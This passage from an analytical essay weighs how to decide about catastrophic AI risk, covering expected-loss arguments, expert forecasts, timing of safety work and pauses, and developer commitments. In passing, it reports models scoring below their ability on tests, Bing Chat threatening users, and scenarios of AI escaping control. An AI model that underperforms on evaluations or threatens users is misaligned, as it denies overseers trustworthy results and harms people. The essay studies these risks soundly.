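Price places the burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the danger, since a wrong dismissal could kill everyone, while Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want to restrict AI. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. Research and monitoring do little harm if the danger is imaginary, so they can be justified by weak evidence. A ban on a useful technology could do great harm if the danger is imaginary, and it takes choices away from people who reject the reasoning behind it. It therefore needs better evidence,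 though not proof.

### Pascal's mugging and a 1 per cent risk

One worry about a low bar is that somebody can always describe a disaster large enough to clear it. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises him an enormous reward tomorrow. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but however small a probability he gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Anyone willing to promise enough could exploit a person who always multiplied probabilities by outcomes.

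The trick depends on a probability too small to test and a payoff that can grow without limit. The case for precautions against a 1 per cent risk of extinction depends on neither. With about 8 billion people alive, that risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is enough to justify precautions without counting future people. People also act on 1 per cent risks in ordinary life. Few would board an aircraft with a 1 per cent chance of crashing, and nobody would call their refusal a mistake in reasoning.

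Price similarly observes that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". But the true probability may be much lower than the claimed ones. Many people use "1 per cent" to mean "I can't rule it out", and they may not have distinguished it from one in 10,000. If the true figure is one in a billion, the argument is much closer to Pascal's mugging. A 1 per cent estimate needs its own support, such as a plausible route to the disaster or evidence from tests, and it should not rise just because somebody describes a worse outcome.

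A similar worry applies to individual measures. Even if the risk is 1 per cent, one research grant might lower it by only one in a hundred million. An effect this small can still be credible. Any one seat belt is very unlikely to save a life, but millions of them save many, and engineers can explain how they work. A grant is worth funding if many such grants together would noticeably lower the risk. If nobody can explain how even a thousand of them would do so, the size of the possible catastrophe is not a good enough reason to fund one.

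### Rival disasters

A critic may say that if a 1 per cent chance of one catastrophe deserves attention, so does every other catastrophe to which someone can assign the same probability. There might be a hundred such scenarios, all competing for the same money and talent.

The list cannot be that long unless the future is extremely dangerous. With 100 independent disasters at 1 per cent each, the chance that at least one happens is 63 per cent. Few critics believe the risk is that high, so they must think most of the stories are much less likely than 1 per cent. Their objection then amounts to asking us to judge each story separately, which is reasonable.

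The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of its expert panel in May and June 2026, provides some evidence on how forecasters divide the risk. It asked about catastrophes in which more than 10 per cent of all people die within five years, so the answers are not extinction odds. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 and 15 per cent from any cause. AI's share of the total risk, calculated from each expert's own answers, had a median of about two-thirds under rapid progress and roughly 30 per cent under slow progress. These experts evidently do not see AI as one of a hundred equal dangers. However, they specialise in AI and might give less thought to other threats.

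How much the rival dangers matter also depends on how much money is requested for each. Spending $10 billion on each of twenty dangers over a decade would cost the United States less than a tenth of one per cent of its GDP a year in total. But spending Jones's uncorrected average of 8.1 per cent of GDP on each of thirteen dangers would take more than the entire GDP. The objection is therefore strong against very large spending on a single speculative risk but weak against moderate spending on several.

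Rival scenarios make a decision harder when they call for opposite actions. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If someone considers that view and its opposite equally likely, and the stakes are equal, expected loss gives them no reason to favour or oppose a restriction. Research into which view is right would still be useful.

### When the worst outcomes dominate

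The calculations so far multiply one probability by one loss. Real dangers have a range of possible losses, and the economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the largest losses in the range can outweigh all the others. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

Suppose a loss of $1 trillion has a probability of 1 in 50, a loss of $2 trillion has 1 in 100, a loss of $4 trillion has 1 in 200, and so on. Each possibility adds $20 billion to the expected loss, so if the series never ends, the total grows without limit. Now suppose the probability falls to a quarter of its previous value each time the loss doubles. The possibilities then add $20 billion, $10 billion, $5 billion and so on, and the total never exceeds $40 billion. Whether the expected loss has a limit therefore depends on how quickly extreme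 outcomes become less likely. When their probability falls slowly, statisticians say that the distribution has a "fat tail".

Weitzman applied this to climate change in roughly the following steps.

1. Scientists do not know exactly how much the planet will warm if carbon dioxide doubles. With limited data, they are also unsure how wide their range of estimates should be.
2. Allowing for that second uncertainty makes extreme warming more likely than an ordinary bell curve implies, and gives the distribution a fat tail.
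3. Extreme warming could reduce people's consumption almost to nothing. In the formula for well-being that Weitzman used, each further loss hurts more than the last, and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.
4. Towards the extreme, the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected loss is infinite.

Taken literally, this would mean giving up almost everything today to secure a little more consumption in the worst future. Weitzman did not recommend that. The loss becomes finite if we cap how bad the end of civilisation would be, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap, which nobody knows how to set. Weitzman warned that a cost-benefit analysis can look precise while leaving out the outcomes that matter most.

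The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, the harm must grow without limit as consumption falls towards zero, and people must be unable to learn about the danger and act in time. The condition about harm has the strange implication that a society would spend any amount to remove even the smallest chance of losing all consumption, for instance to an asteroid. The condition about learning is also doubtful for climate change, because warming takes decades and governments can tighten their policies if it proves worse than expected.

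The theorem does not show that the expected loss from AI is infinite. If each life is worth $10 million, extinction is an enormous but finite loss, and it stays finite when multiplied by a probability. But Nordhaus's condition about learning is more worrying for AI than for climate change, because a sudden loss of control might leave no time to correct a mistake.

### What forecasters have said

The largest systematic attempt to estimate such risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records of forecasting short-term political and economic questions, and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online,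 superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. In later stages they saw the other group's arguments. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament and were offered money for good forecasts and for persuading others.

The two groups did not converge. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the written explanations contained much the same speculation as everyday conversation about superintelligence, and few people changed their minds. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which is much concerned with extinction risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. That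 could help explain the experts' higher figures, but it does not show that they were wrong.

Later surveys used different questions and groups, so their results do not form a trend.

| Group and date | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% |
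| Leading people in the existential-risk field, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

The figure for 2023 comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered this question. Their mean answer was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Grace and Stewart (2024) report that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor object that researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who led the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ*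 that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings.

Estimates vary widely depending on who is asked. The organisers of a debate at Harvard put a slightly altered version of the question to their audience beforehand and got a mean of 50.5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from prominent individuals that range from under 0.01 per cent, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for Yampolskiy. Some warnings have become more urgent. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a researcher at Anthropic, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

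Researchers put the 2023 question to 241 language models, which gave a figure of 10 per cent (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The models learned from human writing, including writing about this subject, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026) notes that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to less conventional ones.

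### Why a record on AI progress does not settle the matter

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of them. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. The largest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent.

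In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems, on the equations that describe fluid flow. Todd also underestimated progress, forecasting a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. The best system had reached 94 per cent by September.

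A forecast of catastrophe combines the chance that very capable machines arrive with the chance that they cause a catastrophe if they do. The errors on mathematics and other tests are mainly evidence about the first, so they do not establish that the experts were also right about extinction. A superforecaster who always expected such machines before 2100, but thought people would keep control of them, has less reason to change the final estimate. If the chance of catastrophe once the machines exist stays the same, faster progress could raise the estimate from 0.38 per cent to 3 per cent only for someone who had earlier put the chance of their arrival this century at about one in eight or less.

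*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on a popular technology podcast. LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates differ, agreed on what present systems can do and on how bad extinction would be. They disagreed about how quickly machines will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. Fast progress on tests is evidence against some expectations of slow progress, but it doesn't show whether people could recover from a failure.

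The tournament's other results don't support a simple verdict either. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all the questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did so by more. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may simply have expected technology in general to advance quickly, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

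Still, faster progress should change some estimates of danger. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Someone who accepted both figures and gave rapid progress a 10 per cent chance would put the overall risk at 2.8 per cent. If they raised the chance of rapid progress to 90 per cent, their estimate of the overall risk would rise to 9.2 per cent. The successful forecasts of AI progress support the shift towards the rapid case, but they do not test whether the risk of catastrophe in that case is 10 per cent.

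### Separating the story from the price

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more disciplined way to make such estimates. One team would write detailed scenarios of possible AI disasters. A separate group of insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, would then estimate the probability of each scenario and the damage it would do. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat with new or improved scenarios.

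The model for this is an exercise the United States government already requires of insurers. In one recent scenario, a car bomb in the centre of Atlanta spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. Insurers must estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. They can do this for an event that has never happened because the instructions specify the street corner, the explosive, the amount of caesium and the wind.

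Carpenter and colleagues want scenario writing to come first because people cannot assign a probability to a disaster that nobody has imagined. Their mathematical framework starts from a standard insurance model, which adds up the losses from events that arrive at random. If a type of disaster happens once in 200 years on average and costs $2 trillion, its expected cost is $10 billion a year. A list based only on past disasters would put the expected cost of every new kind at zero. Writing scenarios identifies some dangers that nobody had imagined, so that underwriters can examine them.

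Keeping the two jobs apart matters because people who have spent months on a story may come to find it too convincing. An underwriter with no attachment to the story can ask which steps are necessary and what might stop it halfway. These questions could lower estimates as well as raise them, since a frightening idea may look much less likely once someone spells out how it would happen. Decision-makers would also need to check whether scenarios overlap, because describing the same takeover in ten ways does not make it ten times as likely.

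The proposal does less to solve the problem of probability than the Atlanta example suggests. In that exercise, insurers assume that the bomb goes off and estimate only the damage. They know what the buildings are worth, but they don't know nearly as well how often a superhuman machine would escape control. Underwriters also normally learn from claims, and a company that sets its prices too low loses money. Nobody would be left to make a claim after human extinction, so the underwriters' figure for that outcome would still be a judgement. The method will probably work better for smaller AI disasters, which may happen often enough for underwriters to discover their mistakes.

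## Acting early or waiting for evidence

Someone who has settled on a probability for a catastrophe still has to decide when to act. People who start work decades ahead may solve the wrong problem, but if they wait until the danger is obvious, they may be too late. The right moment depends on the kind of work, how soon the danger might arrive and what people give up by waiting.

### Which work to do first

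*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes one general reason to work later and four reasons to do certain kinds of work sooner.

The reason to wait is "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may find that developers have built another kind, that a different danger mattered more, or that companies would have done the same work anyway. Littman made the same point in his remark about designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars.

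Course setting means checking whether existing efforts are heading in the right direction, and changing them if not. It is worth doing early because a group that trains specialists in the wrong subject loses much less if it discovers the mistake after two years than after twenty. Self-improvement, such as taking a degree or gaining political influence, is also better done early because people then have longer to use what they gain.

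Growth is work that leads to more work. Ord thought that an hour spent on recruiting people early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. The effect wears off once the most interested people have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse. The remaining reason, serial depth, applies to research with many stages that must be done in order. Extra people cannot fully make up for a late start on such work. Ord was least sure about this reason, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of at most a couple of years.

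Together these considerations favour general preparation early and specific technical research later. Ord roughly estimated that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction might have ten times the value. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a danger is credible or persuades universities to take it seriously, because such research steers or attracts later work.

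This advice assumed there would be time for the preparation to pay off. Recruiting undergraduates will achieve little if human-level AI arrives in five years. But Ord expected most of the risk to be at least 25 years away, because in the survey of 174 experts he used, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers.

### Preparing for an early arrival

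In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, compared an extra unit of safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with a unit aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. He pointed out that only people already at work can prepare for an early arrival, while many people will have a chance to prepare for a late one.

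If present work has no effect on how much work others do later, the value of early-scenario work relative to late-scenario work is

(relative likelihood) × (relative usefulness of work done now) × (total work on the late problem ÷ total work on the early one).

With the median estimates, this comes to

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

The 0.22 means an early arrival was about a fifth as likely as a late one. The 1.5 allows for nearsightedness, since people can see more clearly what would help with machines that will arrive soon. The 10 reflects that there would be much more time, and probably more people, to work on the late problem.

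Cotton-Barratt argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, work on it has diminishing returns, and each doubling of the work should raise the chance of solving it by about the same amount. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years would then help as much as going from 100 to 200, so one extra year would do about ten times as much good on the smaller project.

The answer changes if early work mainly attracts later work. Suppose both fields grow exponentially, so that somebody who adds 1 per cent to the work done so far leaves the total 1 per cent higher ever after. Under the same assumption about returns, that 1 per cent is worth the same whenever the machines arrive. What counts is how easy it is to add 1 per cent, and this is easier in a field that has had less work. The median estimate was that the late problem had already received three times as much work as the early one, which gives

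0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

Work on the late problem is then about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought both assumptions were too extreme and expected the truth to lie between them.

The inputs are only informed guesses by researchers at the institute. Eight of them estimated the relative likelihood after a discussion. The other quantities each had five estimates, made without discussion. Using the lowest estimate for every quantity would change the 3.3 to 0.12, and using the highest would change it to 153. For the growth calculation, the extremes are 0.17 and 17. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the result, and concluded only that early scenarios probably deserved more attention.

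Even so, the calculation shows why a low probability of early arrival is a poor reason to ignore the possibility. People might still ignore it, partly because a researcher who spends twenty years preparing for the machines will look foolish if they do not come soon, even if the preparation was sensible at the time.

### When it pays to keep a choice open

Safety research rarely closes off other choices, but a ban or an expensive regulation may. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If a government does not know whether a valley will be worth more as wilderness or as a reservoir, it can leave the valley alone and flood it later, but it cannot bring the wilderness back afterward. Preserving the valley therefore has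 value beyond current estimates of its worth.

The risk of damage that nobody can undo is a reason to act early, but precautions can be irreversible too, and that is a reason to wait. For example, a company that spends a billion dollars redesigning its products to meet a safety rule will not get the money back if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

A simple example shows how the two compare. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, that it would cause a loss of 100, and that preventing it costs 1. People can pay now, or wait until they know whether the danger is real. If they wait and it is real, there is an even chance that they are too late. The average cost of waiting is

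0.1 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1) = 5.05,

compared with 1 for acting now. Waiting is better only if the chance of being too late is below about 9 per cent. The result changes as prevention becomes more expensive:

| Cost of acting now | Average cost of waiting, with an even chance of being too late | Waiting is better if the chance of being too late is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.05 | below 9% |
| 2 | 5.10 | below 18% |
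| 5 | 5.25 | below 47% |
| 9 | 5.45 | below 89% |
| 20 | 6.00 | anything at all |

When prevention costs 20, waiting is always better, because even ignoring the danger would cost only 10 on average. The same person can therefore reasonably support cheap precautions now and oppose expensive ones without changing their estimate of the probability.

The example assumes that early prevention works. Suppose it has only an even chance of working, because people do not yet understand the danger. If they can try again once they know more, acting now costs about 3.5 on average, which is still less than waiting. But if a failed attempt leaves them unwilling or unable to try again, the average cost rises to 6, and waiting is better. An uncertain precaution is therefore much easier to justify when people can try again if it fails.

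### Two dilemmas about evidence

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the internet as an example of early technical choices that persisted even as their risks became apparent.

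The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related "evidence dilemma", which governments face because AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects. Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt rules that do nothing or cause harm, and those that wait for good evidence may leave people unprotected. Collingridge was concerned with how hard a technology becomes to change, but the evidence dilemma would exist even if AI remained easy to change, because the evidence might still arrive too late.

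Acting early can go wrong, as it can with rules about computing power. Some of these rules impose extra requirements on AI models based on how much computing was used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing when answering. A rule that counts only training computing may therefore miss some of the systems it was meant to cover.

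The case against waiting is that good evidence may not appear by itself. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and that in experiments some have scored below their ability on tests. Some problems show up only after release. In one study, after researchers tuned models to sound warm, the models made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories 10 to 30 percentage points more often, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Developers also keep much of what they know private, and their best internal systems are more capable than any that outsiders can examine.

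Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from being gathered. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never publicly explained the cause, so other researchers could not learn from it. If a government refuses to require such reports because there is too little evidence of danger, the evidence will stay missing. Requiring observed harm also makes governments less likely to act on dangers without a precedent, however likely those dangers are.

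Their opponents ask for less than the phrase "evidence-based policy" suggests. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, Bommasani and co-authors ask for strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. A duty to report accidents commits a government to much less than a ban does, so both sides could accept it while still disagreeing about restrictions. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce measures of this kind, including safety evaluations and incident reports.

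### What delay costs people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superhuman machine that people could control might cure most of what kills them. Many arguments for caution nonetheless treat the world without such machines as safe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building one to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal.

The simplest version assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and would have 1,400 if everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching the machine has a probability x of killing everybody, it raises life expectancy as long as

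(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. At a risk of 96 per cent, for example, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, because one chance in 25 of living for 1,400 years outweighs 24 chances of dying at once. Few people would take that gamble. Bostrom's later models allow for this by making each extra year of life worth less than the last.

A more useful question is how long to wait while safety work lowers the risk. In Bostrom's basic model the best delay is

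t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, here 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Some results are:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% of itself a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
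|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the risk is high and falls fairly slowly. If it falls very quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting usually achieves too little to be worth the deaths.

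However, the formula overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that 1 in 40 people, or 2.5 per cent, die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, since most people die old. Under the formula, if the risk is 20 per cent, a one-year delay is justified only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points. With the actual death rate, about half a point would be enough, which is close to the figure from Jones's model. The correction matters less for long delays, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

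The result also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only how long and how well people now alive will live. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) instead weighs the danger of launching against other threats to humanity's survival. On that approach, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work raises humanity's chance of survival by more than that year's other dangers lower it. Suppose those other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and the launch risk is 20 per cent today and falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year. The best delay is then about 29 years, compared with 8 months in the table.

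Bostrom, replying to critics of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, wrote that he would not endorse counting only existing people, all things considered, but thought the view might form part of a better one. Existing people also care about what happens after they die, so a grandmother who would gain from an early launch of superintelligence might still oppose it for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom notes that her grandchildren might want to hurry for her sake.

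Bostrom's more detailed models suggest that it is often best to develop the machine quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. They assume that safety work speeds up once the finished machine exists, because researchers can then test it and use it to help them. Ord's point about nearsightedness supports this plan, but the plan needs a developer who is able to stop at the crucial moment. Bostrom observes that the leading company may be only a few months ahead of its rivals.

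A badly timed pause could also do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one, which is what made a failed early attempt worse than waiting in the example above. Development might move to less careful countries. Chips and better methods might accumulate during the pause, so that progress jumps when it ends. Bostrom lists these possibilities without estimating how likely they are, and he accepts that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might lead to more money for safety work.

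### Resilience and commitments with triggers

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt forecasts of extinction, so they favour policies that would help whether or not those forecasts are right. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it whatever its cause, to early restrictions. Bengio and colleagues' examples include strengthening power and water systems and developing tools to detect AI-generated content. These defences also help against human criminals, so little of the money is wasted if no machine ever escapes control. They do much less against a catastrophe that nobody survives, or one that leaves people unable to change course.

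If-then commitments are a middle course between restricting AI now and waiting to see what happens. A developer specifies in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the developer will do if tests find them, such as tightening security or stopping work. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models, and several of these documents include if-then commitments.

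This approach is attractive because people can prepare a response without paying for all of it. In the earlier example, where prevention costs 1, preparation might reduce the chance of being too late from 50 per cent to 5 per cent. The average cost of waiting would then fall from 5.05 to about 0.6, so preparing and waiting would cost less than acting at once if the preparation cost under 0.4. But this works only if the tests detect the danger in time, somebody is willing to acknowledge the result, and the response is ready.

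Recent experience raises doubts about the tests. In a review published in May, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI will speed up AI research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about how people used the model, which METR criticised for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

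METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So a developer can cross a threshold without agreement that it has. The low risk is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the threshold came early enough to leave a margin, but that margin will shrink if models improve faster than people can test them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

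### How much time there may be

In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for "transformative" AI. By this he meant systems that could take over the world if they wanted to, and that had at least doubled the pace of scientific and technical progress. He could not rule out that they would arrive within nine months, but thought they might easily take until the late 2030s or beyond.

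Given this uncertainty, Ord thinks some people should prepare for machines that arrive very soon, when society is least ready, while others build institutions and negotiate treaties that may take ten years to matter. He told Wiblin that he also favours a moratorium on superintelligence until society finds a good reason to lift it. Bostrom's plan is instead to develop quickly and pause late, although both men recognise that a restriction could backfire.

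The new median of 2038 puts more than half of the probability within the next 20 years, so Cotton-Barratt's likelihood ratio would rise from 0.22 to at least 1. If nothing else had changed, work on early scenarios would now be worth at least 15 times as much as work on late ones for its direct effects, and at least three times as much for its effects on growth. But many more people now work on AI that might arrive soon, which reduces the value of adding one more. Still, Ord's 2014 case for leaving specific research until later is clearly weaker now that researchers can study systems that may resemble the dangerous ones.

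There is also evidence that progress has sped up since those earlier forecasts. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one, and their estimate was 1.4 times when they included models from all developers.

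If a doubled pace continued, twelve years of progress would take six. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, arguing that a simple extrapolation puts machines that fully drive their own improvement less than a year away. Before METR published its estimate, Ord said he thought such self-improvement would probably not cause an explosion, though he found one credible. METR's figure does not settle this, because it measures well-specified tasks, and much of the work that matters for controlling a company or a country is not well specified.

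Outsiders also have few ways to check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial concern, and possibly a reasonable safety one, but the redactions leave governments to make decisions based on conclusions without seeing the main evidence for them.

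## Why people give rare and distant disasters too little weight

If societies respond late to unlikely disasters, one reason may be that people misjudge rare events. In some psychology experiments people act as if a small probability were larger than it is, and in others as if it were smaller. Much depends on how they learned about the risk.

### Described risks and experienced risks

In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between an 80 per cent chance of a prize and the certainty of a prize three-quarters as large. The gamble was worth more on average, but only a fifth of people took it. Their prospect theory, published in 1979, explains such choices partly as the result of people giving small probabilities too much weight, here the 20 per cent chance of winning nothing. The same tendency could explain why people buy both lottery tickets and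 insurance.

Kahneman and Tversky told people the probabilities. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), let some people find them out for themselves. They divided 100 students in Haifa into two groups and gave each student three choices from a set of six. One group read a description of each gamble. The other group saw two buttons on a screen, and each press drew an outcome from the gamble behind that button. These students could press as often as they liked before deciding which gamble to play for money. Four of the six choices had a safe option:

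| Gamble | Safe option | Took the gamble after reading about it | Took it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |

In the choice most like a disaster, students could accept a small certain loss or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64 per cent accepted the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who had sampled. Across all six choices, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

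The median student who sampled pressed the buttons only 15 times across the two gambles, and 18 of the 25 who could have won 32 never saw that outcome. Small samples tend to make a rare event look even rarer. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with an outcome that has a 10 per cent chance, they should see it twice on average. But about 392 of them will see it once or never, and only about 323 will see it three times or more.

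Later experiments found a smaller gap. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found an average difference of 9.7 percentage points. The difference was about 20 points when one option was safe, and close to zero on their main measure when both were risky. Most precautions against catastrophes resemble the second case, because some risk remains even if they are taken. AI safety research, for example, might lower the risk but would not eliminate it.

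Researchers also disagree about what happens to the gap once people have seen a representative sample. Wulff and colleagues still found a gap, while Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues found that it reversed (*The reversed description-experience gap*). Both groups accept that unrepresentative samples explain a good deal of the gap. This explanation applies best to a catastrophe that has never happened, because nobody has experienced one.

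### What people learn from a clear record

People may know a risk from descriptions, from experience, from both or from neither (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021, *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*). A new parent who reads about a vaccine has only descriptions, and may worry too much about a rare side effect. A doctor who ignores the statistics has only experience. If the vaccine causes a seizure in 2 of every 10,000 children, the doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have a 50% chance of seeing a seizure.

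People have read about a machine takeover, but they also have long experience of its not happening. If they had only the reading to go on, as in the parent's case, the experiments would predict too much fear. Hertwig and Wulff describe a similar situation around Mount Vesuvius, where nearly 800,000 people live in the most dangerous zone despite warnings from volcanologists and offers of money to move. The last eruption was in 1944. By Laplace's rule of succession, someone who has seen n days in a row without an eruption, and knows nothing else, should put the probability of another such day at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 years, or about 7,300 days, that is more than 99.9 per cent.

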